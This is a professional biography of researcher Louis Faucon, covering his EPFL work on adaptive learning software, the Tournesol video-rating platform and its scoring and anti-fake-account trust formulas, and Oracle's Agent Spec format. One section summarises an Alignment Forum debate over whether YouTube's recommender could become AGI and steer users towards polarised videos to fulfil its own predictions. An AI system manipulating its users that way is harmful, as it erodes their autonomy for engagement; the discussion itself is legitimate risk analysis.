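# Louis Faucon and the Tournesol project: a professional biography

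## Doctoral research on learning technology at EPFL, 2016 to 2021

Louis Faucon is an engineer with a doctorate from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Faucon helped build Tournesol, an open-source platform at tournesol.app that uses people's comparisons of YouTube videos to produce public scores of which videos should be recommended more widely. Faucon's GitHub profile lists Oracle as employer and Zurich as location.

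Recommendation algorithms choose which items, such as videos, a platform shows to each user. On GitHub, Faucon attributes an interest in these choices to a wish to improve "the quality of information that grabs billions of hours of human attention daily". Faucon's research before Tournesol was about classrooms and online courses.

### The doctorate and the thesis

By 2016 Faucon was publishing from CHILI, EPFL's laboratory for computer-human interaction in learning and instruction. Its head, Pierre Dillenbourg, supervised his doctorate. A former elementary school teacher, Dillenbourg had applied machine learning to a self-improving teaching system as early as 1986, according to EPFL's *Pierre Dillenbourg* page. A 2019 speaker biography from AMLD, a machine learning conference at EPFL, describes Faucon's interest as learning analytics for "adaptive and self-improving learning environments".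 Learning analytics is the use of data about students' activity to understand and improve teaching. The environments are software that students work in, which adjusts to each student and gets better with the data it collects.

Faucon defended the thesis on 23 July 2021 before a jury chaired by Robert West. Neither EPFL's record of the thesis nor the 2019 biography lists an earlier degree, so where Faucon studied before the doctorate is unconfirmed.

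Faucon (2021), in *Learning Analytics for Adaptive and Self-Improving Learning Environments for Inductive Teaching*, asked how software could support teaching in which students work out a rule from examples instead of hearing it from the teacher. For example, a teacher might show a class a beetle and a wasp as insects, then a spider as a non-insect. One student may conclude that insects have six legs, and another that they have wings. Both rules fit all three examples. A worker ant, which is an insect with six legs and no wings, would show the second student that the rule is wrong but teach the first almost nothing. A teacher with a full classroom can hardly choose examples for each student, and Faucon wanted software that could do this.

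Faucon calls a student's tendency to favour some features over others an inductive bias. In an experiment with 222 students who sorted images into categories, these biases differed from person to person. Telling students they were wrong shifted their choices, but the effect faded after a short time. This suggests that learning software will often need more than one well-chosen counterexample to correct a student. The thesis also contains algorithms that extract the biases from data, track them in each student over time and choose the next example accordingly.

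The papers from these years document two skills: building statistical models of people from their behaviour and writing software that groups use together. Tournesol requires both, but Faucon does not present this research as a step towards it, and any causal link would be a guess.

### Simulated students

Experiments on massive open online courses (MOOCs) are expensive, and the people who run the courses hesitate to risk resources on them. In *Semi-Markov model for simulating MOOC students* (2016), Faucon, Kidziński and Dillenbourg proposed generating artificial students before running an experiment. If these behave enough like real ones, researchers can use them to estimate how many participants the experiment will need.

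The three used data from 61 EPFL courses on Coursera and edX, with about 500,000 students and 23 million logged events. They kept four kinds of event: playing a video (51% of the total), submitting an assignment (33%), visiting the forum (15%) and posting there (1%). They used a fifth marker for the end of each day.

A Markov chain, the obvious model for such sequences, chooses the next activity based only on the current one and represents repetition poorly. Its most probable run of any activity has length one, and longer runs become steadily rarer, whereas students tend to watch several videos in a row. Similarly, for people who log in about every three days, it can reproduce the average gap but still makes a one-day gap the most common. The semi-Markov version draws the length of each run from a Poisson distribution, in which r repetitions have probability e^(−λ)·λ^r / r!, so typical runs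 are close to the average, λ.

A single chain cannot describe every student, so the model has K classes of student, each with its own transition probabilities and average run lengths. Expectation-maximisation fits the model without labelled students. It starts by assigning students to classes at random, then computes the best parameters for each class, uses them to recompute each student's probability of belonging to each class, and repeats the last two steps. With K set to three for illustration, the classes are easy to interpret. Over four weeks, 100 simulated students of one class submitted 1,535 assignments and played 1,060 videos, while 100 of another submitted 442 and played 2,363. For the full data, Faucon and colleagues settled on 10 to 15 classes, because beyond 15 the model mostly fitted noise.

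They checked the simulation against students whose data they had held back, comparing the share of real and simulated students who did more than n of each activity, for n up to 50. The error was small. But matching these totals does not show that simulated students would react to a redesigned course as real ones would, which matters a good deal if the aim is to plan experiments. *Modeling MOOC Student Behavior With Two-Layer Hidden Markov Models*, a later paper from other researchers, lists the 2016 model among those that fix the unit of time in advance, in this case the day. The simulator's code is under Faucon's own GitHub account, which hints that he did the programming.

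In a semester project for EPFL's doctoral school, Faucon also analysed the records of a single programming course. *Exploring students learning approaches in MOOCs* (Faucon, 2017) compared students who began with the video lectures, students who went straight to the assignment, and students who did both at different times. More than 10,000 people took part in the assignments. The groups differed significantly in overall performance but looked very similar in assignment grades, number of submissions and time between submissions.

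Simulated students also served to test software that improves itself. Such software has to try out activities to learn which ones teach well, but students who get a poor activity learn less. Faucon and Dillenbourg treated this as a bandit problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Addressing the Exploration/Exploitation Trade-off*. The name refers to a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Their rule scores each activity by its estimated chance of leading to success plus a bonus, √(log t / tᵢ), where t counts all choices so far and tᵢ counts how often the software has chosen activity i. Rarely tried activities get a large bonus, which shrinks as the software chooses them more often.

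To make the simulation realistic, they fitted their model of learning to the grades of about 6,500 EPFL students in 36 courses. In the largest of three experiments, 5,000 simulated students each did 3 of 30 activities and then took a test. The bandit rule reached a total of 4,037, apparently the number who passed, against 2,714 for activities chosen at random. The stronger alternatives gave random activities to a first batch of students and then switched to whatever had worked best. With a batch of 1,000, this approach did better than the bandit rule, reaching 4,204, but with 200 or 2,000 it did slightly worse. The advantage of the bandit rule is therefore that nobody has to guess the right batch size. Faucon and Dillenbourg acknowledged the main weakness, that their simulated students all learn in the same way. In the thesis, Faucon analysed another method for the same dilemma, Thompson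 sampling, which chooses each option with roughly the probability that it is the best, given the data so far.

### FROG, a tool for running group activities

FROG ("Fabricating and Running Orchestration Graphs") is open-source software that lets a teacher plan a lesson as a diagram and then run the lesson from it. The diagrams come from a 2015 book by Dillenbourg. Håklev, Faucon and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a design and a working prototype in *Orchestration Graphs*, with large online courses in mind.

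In an orchestration graph, each activity is a box. The box's horizontal position shows when the activity happens, and its vertical position shows whether students do it alone, in teams or as a whole class. Lines connect the boxes, and a line can carry an operator, a small program that uses what students produced in one activity to prepare the next. For example, an operator might collect everyone's answers to a question and group students who disagree.

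The paper's example is a lesson on earthquake protection in San Francisco. Each team has four members, who play the mayor, a seismologist, a security officer and an insurance agent. The teams begin to discuss, then split up so that students with the same role can meet. They return to their original teams with what they learned, and the lesson ends with the whole class together. A schoolteacher can manage this for thirty pupils with sticky notes, but for thousands of students online, even a simple variation on a platform's built-in peer review took more programming than most course teams could take on. The prototype moved the data and the groups through the lesson automatically, and it gave the teacher a live dashboard with controls for rearranging groups or changing the order of activities mid-lesson.

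Håklev and colleagues had not yet run trials with students and reported no measurements of learning. A companion paper by the same team, *FROG* (2017), adds a case study of one teacher who used the tool to try a variation on this kind of lesson. By February 2019, according to EduTechWiki's *Fabricating and running orchestration graphs*, several classes in Switzerland and abroad had used FROG successfully. That November EPFL opened an online course on lesson design. Participants would sketch graphs on paper and then learn the software, according to EPFL's announcement, *MOOC: Instructional Design with Orchestration Graphs*. WonderLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, later built a project on FROG to bring notes that students write between classes into live video meetings.

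It is unclear how much of FROG is Faucon's work. Stian Håklev is the first author of both 2017 papers, and Faucon is the second. "FROG, A Tool to Author and Run Orchestration Graphs: Affordances and Tensions" followed in 2019 and is listed on the *Louis Faucon* page of the bibliography site csauthors.net. Faucon has pinned FROG next to Tournesol on GitHub.

### Predicting progress and inferring categories

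When a whole class changes groups at once, the teacher has to decide when to end the current activity. Stopping too early keeps slower students from finishing the exercise, while stopping too late leaves faster students idle. Faucon, Olsen and colleagues built estimators that predict, during an activity, how far each student will get (*Real-Time Prediction of Students' Activity Progress and Completion Rates*, 2020). The estimators apply to computer-based activities that divide into a sequence of smaller tasks.

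Near the start, when there was little data on any one student, using the average pace of the class improved the predictions over a baseline. The team also tried giving the smaller tasks different weights, so that finishing one could count for more progress than finishing another. This was less successful, and it made the predictions worse in activities where the fast students behaved differently from the rest.

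The other 2020 paper, *A Bayesian Model of Individual Differences and Flexibility in Inductive Reasoning*, concerns the inductive biases at the centre of the thesis. It describes a model that predicts which category a student will choose for a new example. The model gives each student a profile of biases towards particular features and updates it as the student answers and receives feedback. On data from 222 students and three topics, it predicted 75% of choices correctly, "10% greater" than a baseline model, which puts the baseline at 65% if the figure means percentage points, or about 68% if it is a ratio. The improvement is moderate either way. For choosing examples, the profile may matter more than the prediction accuracy, because the choice depends on which wrong rule a student is likely to hold.

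### One teacher, many learners

*Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2019 with Faucon as sixth of eight authors, treats the same choice of examples as a mathematical problem. Each of N learners is a point in a space of d dimensions, the correct answer is another point, and every example moves each learner towards it at a speed that depends on the learner. The teacher must show everyone the same example, and picks the one that most reduces the learners' average squared distance from the answer. The team proved that a teacher who knows every learner's position and speed can bring the class within a small error ε of the answer with a number of examples proportional to min(d, N)·log(1/ε). Tailoring examples to each learner takes on the order of N·log(1/ε), so teaching a large class together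 requires far fewer examples when the subject is simple (d is small). However, students then sit through examples meant for others. Experiments with 300 simulated learners therefore weighed the teacher's effort against the students' time. Teaching the whole class together worked best when learners were similar and their time was given little weight, and individual teaching worked best when their time was given a lot. In between, it was better to split the class into groups of similar speed or similar prior knowledge. A second test, on telling butterflies from moths, simulated 60 learners using the real mistakes of online workers and gave similar results. The proof allows for some error in what the teacher knows, but no human class took part in the comparison. For handwriting, the team used samples from 1,014 children to generate letters and showed which ones the algorithm would select, but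 did not test whether any child's writing improved.

Faucon's publication list also includes the 2019 conference paper "Towards an Adaptive Upper Limb Rehabilitation Game with Tangible Robots".

### Bayes-Up

Outside the laboratory, Faucon wrote a quiz app, which is also pinned on the GitHub profile. In *Bayes-Up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Faucon calls it a hobby project and credits the idea to a post by Lê Nguyên Hoang on "Bayesian examination". Users give each option in a multiple-choice question a probability instead of ticking one answer, and a quadratic scoring rule rewards them for honesty. In its simplest form, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

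About 1,300 users had answered some 30,000 questions between the end of December 2019 and the time of the post. Replying to readers, Faucon wrote that graphs from the app "clearly show overconfidence". The users had chosen to take quizzes online, so the finding may not apply to other people. One reader objected that when a user had been right every time they claimed certainty, the range drawn on the app's graph could exclude 100%. Faucon agreed that this was confusing, recomputed the ranges and added a second graph based on the reader's suggestion.

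The thesis ends with a closely related idea, which Faucon calls probabilistic testing. A student who answers "60% insect" for the ant, rather than just "insect", also reveals how firmly they believe the rule about wings. In preliminary work, Faucon found that such tests let software estimate a student's inductive bias more quickly.

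## The start of Tournesol, 2020 to 2021

In 2020, while still a doctoral student, Faucon seems to have been one of three hosts of the Robustly Beneficial Podcast, which discussed a paper on AI ethics every week. The episode list names the hosts only as "Lê, Mahdi and Louis". Louis is almost certainly Faucon, because the Robustly Beneficial Wiki links to the podcast as its own and lists Lê Nguyên Hoang, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Louis Faucon as the wiki's main authors. Most of the wiki's writers belonged to a group that met regularly at EPFL.

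Hoang researched the safety of algorithms at EPFL and ran a popular science YouTube channel, Science4All. In 2019, Hoang and El-Mhamdi published a French book on making AI beneficial. They argued that the urgent risks came from algorithms people already used every day to read the news or watch YouTube, according to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*.

Several episodes covered ideas that Tournesol would later use. The fifth was about an EPFL thesis by Lucas Maystre on learning people's preferences from comparisons between two options. The ninth discussed WeBuildAI, a method for letting people take part in designing an algorithm that makes ethical decisions. The twelfth dealt with bandit methods in clinical trials, which Faucon had studied for choosing learning activities. The listing names no speakers for these three episodes, but it names Louis in the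 tenth, on misinformation in social media, and in the twentieth, on a paper about the online competition between supporters and opponents of vaccination.

### Recommendation algorithms and public health

Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020) returned to the vaccination paper in *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health*, which the Tournesol project later dated 2021 in its citations. That paper's model, based on discussion groups with 100 million Facebook users, had predicted that anti-vaccination views would dominate within a decade. Hoang and colleagues argued that public discussion of AI and health was mostly about future uses such as drug discovery, while recommendation algorithms already influenced billions of people every day and could spread good health information as widely as misinformation.

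They argue that information and habits are among the best treatments available for some conditions, including obesity and COVID-19. But effective health messages are hard to write. In one randomised trial, the French slogan about eating five fruits and vegetables a day had a negative effect on what teenagers ate. In another experiment, 65% of teenagers chose a healthy snack after reading about the social risks of obesity, compared with 55% of those who read about the health risks. The best message therefore depends on the audience, and recommendation algorithms are designed to match content to people. Platforms could also use bandit methods to learn which messages work.

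The article cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users as evidence that platforms can change behaviour. Removing 10% of negative posts from their feeds led them to write slightly more positive posts within a week. But none of the cited experiments tested an algorithm that promotes health content and then measured whether anyone became healthier, so the size of the opportunity is a guess. The article also acknowledges that misinformation spreads without recommendation algorithms, for example in WhatsApp groups.

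As a partial solution, the article proposes asking experts which of two items is better and combining their answers with a voting rule that rewards honesty. The results would matter little unless large platforms used them, so the three want health organisations to declare the issue a priority and pressure the companies. They mention Tournesol as a recent proposal that combines these elements and credit it to Hoang alone.

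### The founding and Faucon's part in it

Hoang told VentureBeat that Tournesol came out of "five years of discussions with my colleagues at EPFL". He and "a few friends" then developed the platform in their spare time for a year, and in April 2021 they created the Tournesol Association, a Swiss non-profit, to support it. The site was already open by then, and had probably launched in January 2021 or earlier. According to a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want, the team had launched it "last month", and another post dated 25 February 2021 links to that one.

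Whether Faucon was a co-founder is unconfirmed. VentureBeat describes Hoang as one of the co-founders but does not name the friends. Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang* calls Hoang co-founder and president, and SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang* calls him a co-founder, but neither mentions Faucon.

The best evidence of Faucon's role is the project's first full paper, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), *Tournesol*, which lists Faucon second of 16 authors. The order is not alphabetical, so second place suggests a substantial contribution, but the paper does not specify each author's contribution. It lists Faucon's only affiliation as the Tournesol Association, whereas the public-health article listed EPFL. The change is consistent with the end of Faucon's doctorate that year. The new affiliation is weak evidence of a founding role, because 15 of the 16 authors list the association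 and five of them list nothing else.

### The argument about uncontrolled data

The paper's central claim is that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". An algorithm that learns from data reproduces what is in the data. The most influential algorithms learn largely from material that users put on the web. Anyone can add to this material, including through fake accounts, and Facebook alone had removed more than five billion of those in a single year. Someone who controls enough of the data can therefore control what the algorithm does.

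Some learning methods can tolerate a certain amount of malicious data, but Hoang and colleagues point out that no method can protect against a majority of malicious sources. They conclude that safe algorithms need a large and secure set of human judgments to learn from. To their knowledge no such dataset existed, so by their reasoning no learning algorithm could be safe yet. Tournesol was meant to supply such a dataset.

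The argument that a secure dataset must come first is less convincing than the account of what can go wrong with open data, because good data is only part of what a safe algorithm needs. According to the paper, it is unclear how to turn Tournesol's judgments into a goal that a recommendation algorithm could safely pursue, and this is arguably the hardest problem the project raises.

Tournesol could also only partly protect its own data from fake accounts, which let one person gain influence by opening many of them. The project verified contributors who had an email address from a trusted domain, such as EPFL's or the World Health Organization's, but not Gmail's. The team admitted that this could not rule out fake accounts and that it excluded most potential contributors. It planned to verify more people through vouching, in which one contributor states that another account belongs to a real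 person who uses no other account.

### From slider to scores

A contributor to Tournesol selects two videos and moves a slider between them. A setting of 0 means the left video is far better, 100 means the right one is, and 50 means they are equally good. The team preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use rating scales differently. For example, a maths video reviewed by very rigorous people might get a lower mark for reliability than a worse video on another topic reviewed by more lenient people.

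By default, the slider is about one criterion, whether a video "should be largely recommended". Contributors could also compare videos on nine optional criteria:

- reliable and not misleading
- important and actionable
- engaging and thought-provoking
- encourages better habits
- clear and pedagogical
- layman-friendly
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks
- entertaining and relaxing

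The method scored videos on each criterion separately, and viewers could choose how much each criterion counted in their own recommendations. Videos that scored well on reliability also tended to score well on clarity and resilience to backfiring.

To turn comparisons into scores, the method first rescales the slider to a number r = (slider − 50)/50, which runs from −1 to 1. It also gives each contributor an individual score for each video. Let t be the contributor's score for the left video minus the score for the right one. Each comparison then adds a penalty of

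ln(1 + e^(t·r))

and the method looks for the scores that make the total penalty as small as possible. Suppose the contributor moves the slider all the way to the right, so r = 1. If the right-hand video is one point ahead, t is −1 and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are level it is 0.69, and if the right-hand video is one point behind it is 1.31. The method therefore raises the score of the right-hand video relative to the left. (The paper's explanation of the formula at one point has r = 1 favour the left-hand video, but the formula only makes sense with the slider's convention.)

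The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which resembles the Elo system for ranking chess players. The model assumes that every comparison has a winner, so it is poorly suited to a slider. When a contributor leaves the slider in the middle, r is 0 and the penalty is ln 2 whatever the scores are, so the judgment that two videos are equally good has no effect. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this. The formula also cannot represent a slight preference, because with the slider at 60, the penalty keeps falling as the scores move further apart.

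What stops the scores from drifting apart is a second penalty, which ties each individual score to the video's global score, the single score that combines everyone's judgments. A third penalty keeps the global scores close to zero. Writing θ for an individual score and ρ for a global score, the method minimises

Σ ln(1 + e^(t·r)) + λ Σ w·|θ − ρ| + λν Σ ρ²

where the first sum runs over all comparisons, the second over all contributors and videos, and the third over all videos. The platform set both λ and ν to 1. The weight w is R/(3 + R), where R counts how often the contributor has compared that video with others. Three comparisons give a weight of 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5, and nine give 0.75.

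The second penalty pulls a contributor's scores and the global scores towards each other. Its effect on the contributor's scores matters most when the contributor has made few comparisons. Suppose someone compares two videos once, and both have a global score fixed at 0. Each video has a weight of 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. With the slider all the way to the right, the individual scores end up ln 3 ≈ 1.1 points apart. With the slider anywhere from 50 to 75, they do not separate at all, because the comparison is too weak to overcome the pull of the global scores. A cautious contributor therefore had to make more comparisons than a decisive one to have any influence. The team had noticed that, on similar videos, one of its contributors kept the slider near the middle while another moved it to the extremes, and listed this as a problem to solve.

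The same penalty pulls the global score towards the contributors' individual scores. Suppose one contributor has a weight of 0.5 and their individual score for a video is fixed at 5. The global score is then the ρ that minimises 0.5·|5 − ρ| + ρ². At the minimum, the pull towards 5, which has a strength of 0.5, equals the pull back to zero, which has a strength of 2ρ, so ρ = 0.25. Four such contributors pull with a combined strength of 2, which moves the global score to 1, and 20 move it to 5.

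Keeping each contributor's influence this small protects the scores. That influence depends on w, not on how extreme the individual score is, so someone who scored the video at 500 would also move it only to 0.25. If four contributors score a video at 5 and a fifth, with the same weight, scores it at −500, an ordinary average would be −96, while Tournesol's global score would be 0.75. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one unit force". It was useful on a platform where a few people made most of the comparisons.

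The drawback was that a video with few contributors could not get a high score, however good it was. The team planned to reduce ν as the platform grew, and showed that the ranking of videos was sensitive to both settings. With many very active contributors, the settings would hardly matter, and each global score would be close to the median of the individual scores. The team also wanted honesty to be every contributor's best strategy. A theorem guarantees this for a related method but, according to the paper, does not quite apply to Tournesol. Since September 2023, the platform has used a different method, called Solidago.

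### Who the contributors are

VentureBeat objected that Tournesol's results would be skewed if its contributors were unrepresentative, even though its method limits each person's influence. People who feel strongly about a cause are more likely to sign up, while others may never hear of the platform or may lack the equipment to take part. Hoang acknowledged these problems but argued that crowdsourcing was still a sensible replacement for YouTube's own system, which favours "engagement" because it brings in advertising money.

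This is a reasonable answer to whether Tournesol could be better than YouTube, but it does not make the volunteers representative. The 2021 paper addresses this problem more directly. It predicts that young, technology-savvy men will be overrepresented and suggests giving more voting power to contributors from underrepresented groups. Contributors would have to supply personal information, which some may not want to do, and the adjustment could not represent the views of groups with no contributors. The list of trusted email domains probably added to the imbalance, since it favoured people at universities and other institutions.

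VentureBeat also mentioned research on Reddit, where a single early upvote can lead to many more. Tournesol was less exposed to this effect because contributors could not see other people's judgments while making their own. Hoang considered the lack of data the main limitation "by far".

### Tournesol as work on AI risk

The Alignment Forum post *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* discussed whether the project could also help prevent a catastrophe. According to the post, Hoang thought it quite likely that YouTube's recommendation algorithm would within about ten years become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's. The post does not mention Faucon. Its author was less confident than Hoang but took the idea seriously, because YouTube had a financial incentive to improve the algorithm, an enormous supply of videos to train it on, and Google's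 money and researchers.

A recommendation algorithm could make its own predictions come true. If it is designed to maximise viewing time, it might push people towards polarised political videos, after which they look for more of the same. One recommendation has little influence, but people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day, and recommendations accounted for 70% of that. If this risk is real, Tournesol was the most direct attempt to align YouTube's recommendation algorithm.

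Commenters doubted several steps. One argued that developers usually score such models on how well they predict past data, which the model cannot affect, so there is little reward for self-fulfilling predictions. The author agreed that the worry applied more to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Google researchers had tried reinforcement learning on YouTube, but nobody outside the company knew what the platform used.

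Another commenter thought the costs would be prohibitive, because making the algorithm 100 times larger might require about 30 times the revenue, and it was hard to imagine advertisements becoming that much more effective. The commenter then became less sure, since the language model GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than GPT-2 and much better. The same person also made what seems a stronger objection, that YouTube was not trying to build an AGI and a company that was trying would get there first. The author agreed. The author also passed on Hoang's reply to the point that YouTube can only recommend existing videos, which was that with so many available, one is probably close to whatever the algorithm would ideally show.

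The post's other argument is that a large set of careful human judgments, including the mistakes and attacks found in any real dataset, would let researchers test methods for teaching AI systems what people value. This argument does not depend on the points above and is the better case for Tournesol as alignment research, although the project would need to attract enough contributors.

One reader wanted a way to dispute other people's ratings, since some users click on the wrong thing or misunderstand the question. Someone evidently on the project replied, suggesting that contributors who claimed the highest confidence be asked for a written comment, which others could then dispute. The replier added that the current algorithms were "by no means a final solution" and that the team hoped its data would encourage research on better ones.

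## Later Tournesol papers and work at Oracle, 2022 to 2026

Since his doctorate, Faucon has published on the security of Tournesol's scores, in a preprint that the team revised over two years, and on a common format for AI agents, in his work at Oracle.

### Vouching and trust

Hoang and colleagues submitted *Tournesol: Permissionless Collaborative Algorithmic Governance with Security Guarantees* on 30 October 2022. They object that companies and governments design and change recommendation algorithms on their own, using data that increasingly comes from fake accounts. "Permissionless" means anyone can take part without asking. By the submission date, over 3,000 contributors had made over 50,000 comparisons of over 10,000 videos. The average of about 17 comparisons each is probably misleading, since a few people made most of the comparisons in 2021.

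To limit attacks by fake accounts, the team combined the trusted email domains from 2021 with vouching and gave every account a trust score between 0 and 1.

An account with a trusted email address starts at 0.8, and any other account starts at 0. The rest comes from vouches. Someone with trust T who has vouched for n accounts passes on to each of them

0.8 · T / (s + n)

where s is a constant, which the team set to 10. The method adds what an account receives to its starting trust and cuts off the total at 1. Without the constant, a fully trusted user's only vouch would be worth 0.8, as much as a trusted email address. With it, the vouch is worth 0.8/11, or about 0.07, so a newcomer needs eleven such vouches to match the email address.

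Suppose a fully trusted user turns dishonest, opens a thousand fake accounts and vouches for all of them. Together they receive 0.8 × 1,000/1,010, or about 0.79, which is less than 0.001 each. The fake accounts can then vouch for further accounts, or for one another, but each round passes on at most 80% of the trust from the round before. The total can therefore never exceed

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8/0.2 = 4

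One person's vouches can shift at most 4 units of trust, which equals the combined starting trust of five accounts with trusted email addresses. Opening a million fake accounts instead of a thousand does not raise this limit.

The limit applies to vouches, not email addresses, so anyone who can create addresses at a trusted domain would still get 0.8 for each. The choice of domains therefore probably matters more to Tournesol's security than the vouching formula. The limit is also per person, so a hundred trusted users acting together could in principle shift a hundred times as much as one.

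### Solidago

In September 2024 the team rewrote the preprint as *Solidago*, after the scoring method that had run the platform for a year. Faucon is again among the authors. The new version presents the method as something any community could use to score any set of items, in six steps that can be replaced separately:

1. Email addresses and vouches give each user a trust score.
2. Trust scores become voting rights, which can differ from video to video and leave some room for users with little trust.
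3. A statistical model estimates each user's individual scores from that user's comparisons.
4. A scaling step puts the scores of different users on a similar scale.
5. An aggregation step combines them into a global score for each video and limits how far one user can move it.
6. A final step converts the global scores into numbers that are easy to read.

The team also made vouches more valuable by lowering the constant s from 10 to 5. A fully trusted user's only vouch now passes on 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13, and six such vouches match a trusted email address. The limit of 4 units stays the same because it depends only on the factor of 0.8. But small attacks become more effective. Someone who vouches for five fake accounts can now give them 0.40 in total, up from 0.27.

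The third step repairs a flaw in the 2021 method, which ignored a slider left in the middle and could not represent a slight preference. Solidago uses a generalised Bradley-Terry model. With t (the left video's score minus the right one's) and r (the rescaled slider position) as before, each comparison now adds a penalty of

ln(sinh(t)/t) + r·t

With the slider in the middle, r is 0 and the penalty is smallest when the two scores are equal, so a judgment that two videos are equally good pulls their scores together. With the slider at 60, r is 0.2 and the penalty is smallest when the right-hand video is about 0.6 points ahead, then rises as the gap widens. The penalty keeps falling as the scores move apart only when the slider is at either end, and there a second penalty on large scores limits the gap.

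The fourth step corrects for differences in how contributors use the slider, the other problem the team had noticed in 2021. It works only where contributors have scored some of the same videos, which limits it on a platform with many videos and few very active contributors.

### Faucon's role and the state of the platform

The 2022 preprint lists its seven authors alphabetically, so the order does not show how much Faucon contributed. The code statistics do not show this either, because they are not split by person. According to RepositoryStats' *tournesol-app / tournesol*, the project had 1,616 commits (saved changes to the code) by 17 February 2025, 1,182 of them made on the main branch since January 2022. Most of the programming therefore came after the year in which the Tournesol Association was founded. Whether Faucon has held an office in the association or a fixed position in the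 development team is unconfirmed.

The 2024 revision is Faucon's latest dated work for Tournesol, though Faucon's GitHub profile still mentioned the project in November 2025. The profile's statement of purpose begins "Looking to do some good in the world", gives better information as the means, and ends "With @tournesol-app". Oracle is listed on a separate line as the employer, so the aim is linked to Tournesol and not to the job.

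Recent figures for Tournesol are incomplete. Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the code on 15 March 2025, and the association updated its Chrome extension on 18 April. The extension puts Tournesol's recommendations on the YouTube home page, even for people without an account, and lets contributors compare videos they have just watched. Its Chrome page still carried an appeal for "a very large panel of citizens" to take part in the research. In May 2026 the Firefox version had 1,707 users. That figure excludes Chrome users and includes people who never compare videos, so it doesn't measure the platform's audience or the number of comparisons people make, but it does suggest that Tournesol remains tiny next to YouTube.

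### Agent Spec

Faucon's job title and start date at Oracle are unconfirmed. The clearest evidence of Faucon's work there is *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, a technical report from October 2025 (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) with 19 authors, all from Oracle. Faucon is seventh in the alphabetical author list.

The report concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and uses tools such as a web search to carry it out. Developers usually build them with a framework, a software library that handles the conversation, the tools and the order of the steps. Popular frameworks include LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. Each has its own way of describing an agent, so moving an agent to another framework means rewriting much of it. A team may have to do this if its framework is discontinued. Microsoft, for example, has deprecated AutoGen in favor of a newer framework.

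Agent Spec is a common format for these descriptions. Amini and colleagues compare it to ONNX, which lets developers train a machine-learning model in one library and run it in another. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) already connected agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent let agents exchange messages, but neither standard described how an agent itself works.

The format has two main kinds of building block, Agents and Flows. An Agent is a language model with instructions and tools that decides what to do next. A Flow is a graph of steps whose order the developer sets, which makes it more predictable but less flexible than an Agent. A Flow can contain an Agent as a step, and an Agent can use a Flow as a tool.

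A flow connects its steps with control-flow edges, which determine which step can come next, and data-flow edges, which determine which output goes to which input. The distinction matters when a process branches or repeats. For example, one step might draft an answer, a second check it and a third revise it before the check runs again. The checking step can receive its text from either the first or the third step, and it uses whichever ran most recently. Faucon had earlier worked on a graph of connected activities in the classroom software FROG, though no source links the two projects.

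A developer can write the description in Python with Oracle's PyAgentSpec library and export it as a text file in JSON or YAML. The file lists each component once, with its type, settings, inputs and outputs, and other components refer to it by an identifier. Software that loads the file can check it for errors before anything runs, such as a Flow without a starting step or an Agent without a language model.

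A framework must turn these descriptions into working objects to run the agent. WayFlow, Oracle's own framework, reads the format directly. Oracle's *Agent Spec* explains that other frameworks use an adapter to translate the file into their terms.

The file contains no executable code, which Amini and colleagues present as a security measure. It gives each tool's name, purpose, inputs and outputs, and specifies whether the tool runs beside the agent, on the user's side, on a remote server or through MCP. Without code, the file alone may not be enough to move an agent, because a tool that runs beside the agent must already exist in the new environment.

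### The same agents on four frameworks

Amini and colleagues tested whether one description could produce a working agent on WayFlow, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. They used three benchmarks:

- SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 factual questions, which the agents could answer with the help of a web search. The team acknowledges that searching makes the test easier than intended.
- BIRD-SQL asks for database queries that answer questions in ordinary language. The team used 1,534 of them.
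- τ²-Bench simulates customer service. The team chose its retail setting, in which another language model plays the customer, and the benchmark scores both what the agent does and what it tells the customer.

The agents in the table below are ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and using tools. They ran on GPT-4.1 mini for SimpleQA Verified and on GPT-4.1 for the other two benchmarks. Both are older OpenAI models, so the comparison between frameworks is more informative than the absolute scores.

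| Framework | SimpleQA Verified (F1, %) | BIRD-SQL (% correct) | τ²-Bench, one attempt (%) | τ²-Bench, all of four attempts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WayFlow | 79.0 | 54.1 | 64.7 | 43.0 |
| LangGraph | 75.5 | 53.7 | 71.5 | 51.8 |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 52.6 |
| CrewAI | 81.1 | 54.3 | 62.5 | 38.6 |

Every framework produced a working agent, which was the main aim. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1 mini scored 17.8% without tools, so all four agents must have been using the search successfully. On BIRD-SQL, the frameworks scored almost the same, but the tools did not help, since a single call to GPT-4.1 scored 54.4%, slightly more than any of the agents.

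Amini and colleagues conclude that the results confirm "consistent behavior" across frameworks. This is too strong for τ²-Bench, where the same agent description succeeded 73.5% of the time on AutoGen and 62.5% on CrewAI. The team explains that frameworks add their own instructions to the developer's and request tools differently. A company that moves an agent with Agent Spec would avoid much of the rewriting but would still have to test the agent again.

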